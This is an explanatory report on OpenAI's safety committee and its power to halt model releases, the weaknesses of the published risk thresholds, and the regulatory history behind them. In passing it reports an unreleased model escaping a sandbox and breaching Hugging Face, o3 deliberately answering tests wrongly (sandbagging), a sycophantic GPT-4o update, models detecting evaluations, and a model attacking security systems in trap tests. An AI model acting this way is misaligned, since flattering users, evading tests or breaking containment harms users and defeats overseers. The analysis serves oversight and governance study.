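# A safety committee's power to stop AI model releases that published risk thresholds would allow

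## What is the power to stop a release that the thresholds allow?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish policies on when a new model is too dangerous to release without stronger protection. Any such policy raises the question of whether passing its written test is enough. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a committee of its nonprofit parent can stop a release even when OpenAI's own policy would allow it. The commitment is a single sentence in a long legal settlement about OpenAI's corporate form.

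### Models, thresholds and committees

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer trains it, tests it and often lets staff use it before releasing it. Release means making the model available to people outside the company, through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or an interface that other firms use to build products. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

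A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's framework as a process for tracking capabilities that could bring new risks of severe harm. A safety framework works through risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, set in advance, at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or may not release the model at all. A safeguard is any measure that lowers a model's risk, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, restricting access, or protecting it against theft. Lawyers tend to call safeguards "mitigations".

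OpenAI's thresholds have two levels, High and Critical. Each triggers a response, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary on the April 2025 version, though OpenAI had not yet worked out what the response to Critical would be. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model then in development. This was enough for the company to pause some of its training and evaluation work on Astra, even though it had not shown that the model had this capability.

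Other developers have similar schemes. Google DeepMind (2025) uses "critical capability levels" to identify the threats that need its strictest handling. It applies some safeguards before a model reaches those levels, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

A company's board of directors oversees its management, and a board committee is a small group of those directors assigned to one subject, such as audit or executive pay. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had four members in November 2025. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and another member, Paul Nakasone, once commanded US Cyber Command. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. The SSC oversees this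 process but does not run the tests.

### OpenAI's two parts

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. When the present structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held only 26% of the company's shares, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. The Foundation controls the company through special voting rights, which let it appoint every director and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The SSC belongs to the Foundation, and Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, though he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

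Because state attorneys general supervise charities, two of them reviewed OpenAI's plan to reorganise its for-profit arm. Both attached conditions to their decisions not to object.

### The wording of paragraph 11

The California Attorney General (2025) set out the state's conditions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025. Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require mitigation measures, up to and including halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The nonprofit also promises in that paragraph to give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority.

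Delaware's attorney general obtained a matching commitment. The Delaware Department of Justice announced in a press release, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), that the committee "will have the power and authority" to require the same measures in the same circumstances. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, pairs California's paragraph 11 with paragraph 9 of Delaware's formal statement.

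Most of the phrases in California's sentence do some work, so it is worth going through them.

The memorandum says the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to stop a release. OpenAI was telling the attorney general in October 2025 that the committee already held this authority, which OpenAI's board had granted earlier, and promising that the committee would keep it. The following week, in an Associated Press interview carried in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said the agreements largely confirm what the committee could already do. But they also commit OpenAI to someone outside the company, because the nonprofit must now tell California's attorney general before it changes the committee's authority in any material way.

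Paragraph 11 requires the nonprofit to give notice of a change to the committee's authority, but not to get approval. It sets no notice period, whereas paragraph 19 requires at least 21 days' notice for events such as a change of control. Paragraph 11's two sentences are also slightly in tension, because the first promises without qualification that the committee will keep its authority and the second gives a procedure for changing it. The most likely reading is that the nonprofit may make minor changes to that authority but may not abolish the power to halt releases while the memorandum is in force, though a court might read it differently.

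Under the memorandum, the committee can "require mitigation measures", whereas a committee that could only recommend them would depend on management to agree. Kolter has used softer language. He told the Associated Press that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and in court in May 2026 he again spoke of delays it had "formally requested". This is probably politeness, since a request carries more weight when it comes from people who can insist. Still, a request that management accepted is weaker evidence of the power than an order that management disliked but obeyed.

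The words "up to and including" mean that halting a release is the strongest measure available. The committee could also let the release proceed but require stricter refusals, a smaller initial group of users or closer monitoring.

The sentence about "halting the release" covers "models or AI systems". A model is the trained network, while a system also includes the software around it, including the tools it can operate and the data it can reach. On that reading, the committee could stop a new product even if OpenAI had released the underlying model months before. In the interview, Kolter gives the example of an agent that encounters malicious text on the internet and accidentally leaks data. The harm would depend on what OpenAI has connected the agent to, as well as on its model.

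The phrase does not mention training or internal use. The committee might try to restrict them under the broader term "mitigation measures", but if halting a release is the strongest measure available, an order to stop a training run seems to go beyond it. The memorandum does not resolve this.

Lawyers put "for the avoidance of doubt" in front of words that spell out what a clause already means. Its use in paragraph 11 implies that OpenAI and the attorney general regarded the power to stop models that meet the thresholds as part of the committee's general authority, and wanted nobody to argue otherwise. Under that paragraph, an executive whose model has passed every test could not successfully claim that the published framework defines "safe enough" at OpenAI and that the committee's job is only to check that staff followed it.

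Not For Private Gain observed in September 2026 that the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had not updated since April 2025, does not reflect the committee's power to go beyond the thresholds. Someone who read only the framework would not learn that the committee can stop the release of a model that satisfies it. The Delaware press release omits the phrase about doubt, but the commitment means the same thing because the words "even where" already make the point.

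The memorandum does not name the Preparedness Framework when it refers to "the applicable risk thresholds", so the phrase presumably covers whatever thresholds are in force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. Which set applies may not matter much for the committee's purposes, because it can halt a release that satisfies either.

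Thresholds can permit a release in two ways. A model may fall below the threshold, so that no special duty arises, or it may cross the threshold but have safeguards that OpenAI's staff judge sufficient. Paragraph 11 does not distinguish between these cases. The committee could accept all of the staff's measurements and still stop the release.

### What the power changes

Suppose the thresholds either permit or forbid a release, and the committee either agrees to it or objects. That gives four combinations.

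| | Committee agrees | Committee objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds permit release** | OpenAI may release | The committee can halt the release under paragraph 11 |
| **Thresholds forbid release** | No release; paragraph 11 gives no power to approve it | No release |

The power makes a difference only in the top right cell, where the framework allows a release that the committee opposes. In the top left, no one objects to the release. In the bottom row, the framework blocks the release, so the committee's opinion under paragraph 11 changes nothing. When OpenAI held up work on Astra in August 2026 because it could not exclude a Critical capability, the reason came from the framework, so that episode belongs in the bottom row.

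Let $T$ stand for "the thresholds permit release" and $C$ for "the committee does not object". Under the framework alone, OpenAI may release a model whenever $T$ holds. With paragraph 11, it may do so only when $T \wedge C$ holds, so meeting the thresholds is still necessary for release but no longer sufficient. Since every case that satisfies $T \wedge C$ also satisfies $T$, the committee can shrink the set of models that OpenAI may release but can never enlarge it. The committee therefore has one-way discretion, meaning that it can make a decision stricter than the written rule but never more lenient.

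Paragraph 11 gives the committee no authority to approve a release that the framework forbids. If a model reached a threshold for which OpenAI had no adequate safeguards, the committee could not approve its release even if it was convinced that the model would help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI would have to improve the safeguards until the framework allowed the release, or change the framework, which it wrote and has already rewritten once. The bottom row of the table could therefore change if OpenAI revised the framework again.

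In the table, "Agrees" could mean either that the committee voted yes or that it did nothing. A power to halt suggests that a release goes ahead unless the committee acts. But paragraph 9 of the memorandum separately provides for the committee to have an "effective approval right", which suggests that the company must wait for the committee to vote yes. The contract that would settle which applies is not public.

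### Advice, delays, conditions and bans

Several weaker or stronger things resemble a halt from the outside, and news reports can easily run them together.

When a committee's opinion is advisory, management hears it and then decides. Management may defer to the committee every time, in which case an observer sees the same releases and delays as under a binding power. The difference shows only when management and the committee disagree and neither gives way. In that case, "require" in paragraph 11 means that the committee should prevail.

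Delaying a release for more tests is also different from overruling the thresholds, because the committee has not yet reached a view. It asks for data, the release date slips while staff produce it, and the committee may then be satisfied. In his testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, Kolter distinguished formal requests for delay from requests for information that "wound up actually causing a delay". The lost weeks hurt a company in a hurry equally in both cases, but a delay caused by a request for information is much weaker evidence that a committee overruled the thresholds.

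A required safeguard is a condition, and the company can settle the matter by meeting it. Kolter described to the Associated Press a delay that lasts until certain mitigations are in place, which combines a condition with a temporary stop. The power may well usually take this form, since a committee that objects to a model can generally name something that would change its mind. But paragraph 11 does not require the committee to name anything, so the committee could halt a release because no safeguard it knows of would be good enough.

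A permanent ban would go further still. The word "halt" allows for a later restart once the model, the safeguards or the evidence have changed. The paragraph neither grants a power to ban a model permanently nor sets a date by which a halt must end. In practice, a long halt might amount to a ban, because the developer would replace the model with a newer one and whether to release the old one would no longer be at issue.

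### What the text leaves open

Paragraph 11 sets no standard for halting a release. It requires no minimum probability or severity of harm, and no written reasons. Under another paragraph, the committee may consider OpenAI's mission but not the financial interests of shareholders, which doesn't settle how much risk is too much. The range of issues the committee may act on is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the scope of "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain complained in its 2026 review. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only threats to human existence. If he is right, the committee could stop the release of a chatbot for harming its users' mental health, although the Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework concern biological and chemical research, cyber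 operations and AI research.

The paragraph also sets no maximum length for a halt, so one could last ten days or a year. It has no schedule for reviewing a halt and no rule on who may lift it.

The meaning of "release" could matter most. A public launch plainly counts, but it is less clear whether the term covers a preview for twenty partner companies, a version for a government agency, or an update to a model that customers already use. OpenAI describes external deployment as the stage at which models become available to people and organisations "more broadly", and a small preview takes a model outside the company without making it broadly available. If a preview is not a release, OpenAI could give outsiders a model before the power to halt applied.

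Internal use is a harder case because a model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during evaluations, and one of the decisions that led to it was how to test an unreleased model. An order not to release that model would not have kept it from doing damage during the tests.

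A resolution of the nonprofit's board from 15 September 2024 may fill some of these gaps. The memorandum refers to this resolution, which grants the committee its authorities, but OpenAI has not published it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called on OpenAI to disclose it immediately, and the campaign was still asking for it ten months later.

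## Which risks can published thresholds miss?

The committee's power to halt a release matters only if a model can meet OpenAI's thresholds and still be unsafe. Whether that can happen depends on how the thresholds work in practice, especially how much they rely on opinion rather than measurement.

### From a test score to a release decision

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and its second on 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Six weeks later it was still working on a document to codify its newer practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. When it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, on 5 November 2026, it still rated the model on the existing scale, as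 CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. No third version of the framework seems to have followed, so the April 2025 text appears to be in force.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets thresholds in three tracked categories.

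| Category | High | Critical | Required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical** | Gives people with basic technical training real help in making known threats | Helps an expert create a dangerous new threat, or makes one from start to finish using laboratory tools | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release |
| **Cybersecurity** | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or invents and executes new attacks from a general goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release; safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
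| **AI self-improvement** | Amounts to giving every OpenAI researcher an able mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Security controls |

At the Critical level, all three rows require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also names five "research categories", such as long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical levels.

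Before release, OpenAI runs each covered model through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Staff then send the scores to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which consists of OpenAI leaders. The SAG can decide whether the model has reached High or Critical, or ask for deeper study by outside experts or in a laboratory. It considers the scores but is not bound by them, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

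OpenAI's work on Astra shows that a test score may not be enough to decide whether a model meets a risk threshold. In early August 2026, the company could say only that it was unable to rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model, as OpenAI's *Safety overview*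 (2026) announced.

A model that crosses a threshold needs a second report, on safeguards. Staff list the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The SAG judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation.

"OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair, may accept whatever risk remains, and may decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". The SSC can review decisions and demand information, but the framework gives "the Board" the power to reverse them. OpenAI's more recent description, from November 2026, is looser still, saying that the company's determinations at each stage of a model's life "may be reviewed" with the SAG.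 The looser wording could reflect the larger number of decisions the newer process covers, including ones during training.

Who does the measuring is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The framework written for regulators

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new rules in California and the European Union. The framework's bar for severe harm is a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A harm could meet this bar and still fall far short of the one in the Preparedness Framework.

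The two documents otherwise overlap heavily. The newer document's top cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical definition almost word for word, and the document refers readers to the Framework for details of who decides on a release. Material changes go to the SSC for oversight, and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days.

The Frontier Governance Framework adds two risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but sets no tiers for manipulation. A model's ability to manipulate people therefore has no threshold to cross before launch. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. That may well be right for influence campaigns, which depend on what many accounts do together.

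### Harms outside every category

OpenAI tracks a risk under its Preparedness Framework only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the list of tracked risks short, but they also exclude any harm that OpenAI does not yet know how to measure, and many harms that build up slowly across a large number of users.

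On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that caused a problem of this sort. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week after the release, OpenAI published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

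The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresh data. One change added a training reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and the small share of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's expert testers also talked with the model at length, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

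OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable metrics and the vague unease of a few experienced people. It followed the metrics, mainly because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Within two days it was changing the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability, and problems with personality and other behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy and let some users volunteer for an early trial phase.

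No threshold in the Preparedness Framework could have stopped this update. Flattery does not help anyone make a pathogen or break into a server, and the harm was far short of thousands of deaths. A committee with the power to halt releases could have acted on the testers' unease. But people remember this case because the testers turned out to be right, and nobody has published a count of launches where testers felt uneasy and nothing went wrong.

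OpenAI answers this kind of criticism in a footnote to the framework. It says that its other safety work addresses many less severe harms, and that a high bar ensures the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. This is a sensible reason to leave flattery out of a framework for risks as severe as pandemics, but it is less reassuring about how OpenAI handles flattery, because the reviews in that other safety work failed in April 2025. Those reviews also lack published thresholds, so outsiders can't easily check whether a launch passed them.

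Persuasion is a more contested omission, since OpenAI used to track it. The 2023 framework had a Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In the 2025 version, OpenAI moved persuasion to its usage policies and misuse investigations because it judged that persuasion did not meet the new criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing. He accepted that society must supply part of the answer to AI persuasion, but argued that this did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

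OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set up a dedicated workstream for "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that its categories did not yet include. The 2025 version is less explicit about such risks. It commits OpenAI to reviewing its categories periodically, which is useful but will tend to catch a new risk only after somebody has recognised it.

### Tests that understate what a model can do

Leaving contamination aside, a model's test score can't overstate its capability, because testers can only draw out abilities that the model has. A score above the threshold is therefore good evidence that the model has crossed it, but a score below may mean either that the model is safe or that the testers didn't find the right prompt, tool or amount of computing time. Both of OpenAI's frameworks treat any one-off measurement as a lower bound on what the model might do in use.

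Testers sometimes conclude that a model cannot do a dangerous task because it fails an easier task that the dangerous one depends on. This conclusion is sound only if the model was trying, and there is evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline.

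A capable model can score low on a dangerous-capability test by giving wrong answers on purpose. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, let OpenAI's o3 come across a document suggesting that it would not be deployed if it did too well on chemistry questions. In some runs, o3 then deliberately answered incorrectly. The researchers had built the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so the study is weak evidence of how often models do it unprompted.

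The framework's remedy for sandbagging is either to find a test that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. The second option is the right idea, but because the measurement has failed, somebody has to choose the bound.

Ordinary misjudgement can have the same effect without any deception by the model. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI was not monitoring it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The error affected a decision about what to monitor rather than a threshold test, but both start from an estimate of the model's capability.

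OpenAI can correct for weak tests within its own rules. The Frontier Governance Framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, and it did this with Astra in August. OpenAI's staff again judge how much doubt justifies this caution. The committee could halt a release because it did not trust the test, without having to prove that the model had crossed a threshold.

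### Several risks, each below its threshold

OpenAI compares each risk category with its own threshold, so a model can come close to several thresholds without crossing any. The nearest documented case is from February 2025 and involves deep research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and writes reports. OpenAI's first framework, which applied then, had four risk levels from low to critical and let the company release models rated no higher than medium. In the system card, OpenAI rated deep research medium in all four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also warned that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have meant a high rating. The overall rating was medium, and OpenAI released the product.

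Was four mediums worse than one? Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer tolerates a 1% chance of severe harm in each category, and that a model carries a 0.9% chance in each of four unrelated ones. It passes every time. The chance of at least one severe harm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.009)^4 \approx 3.6\%,$$

more than three times the limit that the developer applied. OpenAI's levels describe capabilities and not probabilities, so no such sum is possible from its published ratings, but the logic carries over.

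Risks may also make each other worse. The 2025 framework warns that strong cyber capability combined with long-range autonomy could let a model get around sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to track the other risks. It therefore requires a report on safeguards against misalignment whenever a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. A model just below High in all three categories would not trigger that requirement.

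Such a model has also become harder for outsiders to spot. The 2025 version dropped the low and medium ratings because OpenAI said they had played no operational part in its work. Readers can now learn that a model is below High, but not how far below unless OpenAI publishes the detailed results. Concern about this gap still rests more on argument than on experience, since deep research led to no known catastrophe.

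### How much protection is "sufficient"?

For a model above a threshold, the release decision depends on whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. When OpenAI introduced the 2025 framework, it promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. The forum commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* disagreed, pointing out that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how much assurance is required. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

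The criticism is mostly fair. OpenAI's staff must set a target for each safeguard's effectiveness, but they do so release by release, and the framework's long tables of possible safeguards are explicitly illustrative. The SAG should also make its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible, which is reasonable but only guards against demanding too much.

OpenAI published test results for Astra two days before its release. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps that invited a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without production safeguards, Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

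These are large improvements, but 91.5% may not be enough. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. The true risk could be far lower, because real attempts are not independent and refusal is only one layer of defence. OpenAI also scans conversations for abuse and limits who can use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. The framework contains no pass mark for any of this, and two careful people could disagree about whether the same figures justify releasing the model.

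The Critical level leaves even more to judgement. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026 OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra and let some continue under tighter controls. In September it announced that safeguards must cover two dangers, misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model, and declared the protection sufficient. That list may have been the missing standard, or OpenAI may have set a more exact one internally. As a published standard, the list is thin because it doesn't define how much protection against each danger is enough.

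### Thresholds that the developer can rewrite

The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which goes through the ordinary decision process. OpenAI's leadership therefore makes the final decision on the thresholds as well as on whether to release a model under them.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but under its 2025 revision would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards. The change is real but somewhat smaller than it sounds, because under the first framework OpenAI rated a model again after adding safeguards, so a dangerous model could already earn a medium rating if its protections worked. OpenAI says it dropped this second rating because rerunning capability tests on a protected model was a flawed way to judge the protections. The new method may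 well be better engineering, but it also replaced a simple limit that outsiders could understand with the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

Another change lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously. It must also judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge doing so publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

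There is a decent argument for the clause, since withholding a second copy of a dangerous capability that is already freely available may protect nobody. But the condition about overall risk is easier to satisfy the more reckless the rival has been. If OpenAI would normally demand a level of protection $r$ and the rival offers only $s < r$, OpenAI may choose any level above $s$. The minimum protection then depends on the least careful company that has a comparable model.

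The SAG may also weigh the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. This is part of its ordinary assessment, and the special clause's conditions, including public acknowledgement, do not apply to it. When OpenAI explained Astra's release, it relied on the strength of the safeguards and did not cite the special clause.

Thresholds can also become outdated if a developer leaves them unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dates back to 2023. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before that update. By then, OpenAI had announced new rules for monitoring and isolating models, some of them stricter than anything in the framework, but had not yet added them to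 it.

If OpenAI does loosen a threshold, the committee can still halt a release that the framework used to forbid.

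## Why would a developer accept a body stricter than its own framework?

A developer that writes its own risk thresholds has no obvious reason to let another body block releases those thresholds would allow. OpenAI accepted such a body in stages over almost two years, and took the last step while it needed two attorneys general not to block its restructuring. If OpenAI's board had already created the power for its own reasons, the 2025 agreements are weaker evidence that the company made a concession.

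### From the whole board to a committee

OpenAI had no safety committee when it published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after its board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The framework let the CEO make decisions by default, but the board could reverse them or impose a different course where necessary (OpenAI, 2023). The wording does not limit this power to models that failed a threshold, so on paper the board could already stop the release of a model that passed its tests. The power belonged to the whole board, which could also have overruled a cautious CEO who held back a model that the framework allowed.

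The first Safety and Security Committee, which the board formed on 28 May 2024, was weaker. Its job was to make non-binding recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it. The other members included Altman and five senior employees, among them the heads of preparedness, security and alignment science, so six of the original nine members worked for the company whose decisions the committee was supposed to examine.

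After the 90-day review, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, announced a different committee, an independent oversight committee of the board made up of Kolter as chair and three other directors. Altman and the employees were no longer members. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the safety concerns. It would also approve a new safety framework with defined launch criteria, which gave it a say over the rules as well as individual models.

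It is hard to tell how much regulators influenced this change. Delaware opened its review of OpenAI three weeks later, on 9 October 2024. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. That would put the start in the spring of 2024, before the committee became independent.

### What the attorneys general could contest

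In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run its business and that the nonprofit hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. According to Not For Private Gain, the plan would have left the nonprofit with no control over the company beyond a minority shareholder's powers. The nonprofit's board might have kept its safety committee, but the committee would have had no launches to oversee.

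The two states could object because OpenAI's parent is a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice noted that OpenAI's are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable trusts and protects their assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that operate in California.

They had several possible grounds, one of which was the price. The Markup (2025) reported in January 2025 that Bonta had asked how OpenAI planned to transfer assets out of the charity, and Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. Another ground was control, since a charity that gives up control of a very valuable company loses something even if it keeps shares. The broadest ground was the mission. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an Obsolete newsletter article from the day of the agreement,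 reports that legal experts kept telling its author that the law required OpenAI to prove the change would advance its charitable purpose.

OpenAI (2025) disagreed, telling Bonta in a May 2025 letter that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. Neither attorney general tested the question in court. Elon Musk sued over the restructuring, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that a federal jury sided with Altman and that Musk planned to appeal. That verdict doesn't show how a state with direct authority over charities would have fared.

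OpenAI abandoned its first plan in May 2025, after what Delaware called "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general, and agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the attorneys general wrote to the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce that requirement. The October agreements followed about a month later, and paragraph 11 of California's agreement sets out the committee's power.

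### What OpenAI got in return

In the memorandum, Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring, provided OpenAI's information was accurate and complete. This cleared the way for OpenAI to receive and keep billions of dollars. Obsolete reported that SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had just approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment, and that OpenAI would not have to pay back $26.6 billion to investors who had wanted the change. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits OpenAI had introduced in 2019. Altman told reporters that a stock market listing was now "the most likely path", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

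Altman thought OpenAI needed the deal. He testified in May 2026 that shifting to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. Luigi Zingales, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school who opposed the restructuring, had argued that a cap of 100 times the original investment hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise funds. Whoever was right, the company's leaders behaved as if consent was worth a lot, and that is what matters for explaining why they accepted conditions.

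Consent to the restructuring did not protect OpenAI from later enforcement, and Bonta had expressly reserved all his rights in the memorandum. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that California sued the company on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that doing so created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices.

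### Did the committee already have this power?

Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed existing powers. Readers can partly check this claim against OpenAI's public wording from September 2024.

| | September 2024 announcement | October 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the power** | The committee, "along with the full board" | The committee |
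| **Strongest measure** | Delaying a release until OpenAI deals with the safety concerns | Halting a release |
| **Models that meet the thresholds** | No mention | Explicitly included |
| **What company directors may consider on safety** | No mention | Only the mission |
| **Notice of changes to the committee's authority** | No mention | To California's attorney general, in advance, if the change is material |

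Kolter's claim holds up fairly well. A committee that may delay a release because of "safety concerns", a broad phrase, need not wait for a model to fail a threshold. If those concerns never go away, a delay until they are gone is also a halt. The phrase "along with the full board" weakens the claim because it could mean either that the committee and the board each had the authority, or that the committee could act only with the board's support. On the second reading, the committee gained a power in 2025 that it had not held alone. The unpublished board resolution of 15 September 2024 would probably show which reading is correct.

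Some indirect evidence supports Kolter's version. California Attorney General Bonta relied on OpenAI's representations, including that the committee already had this authority, when he agreed not to object. A false statement would have put the deal at risk for little benefit.

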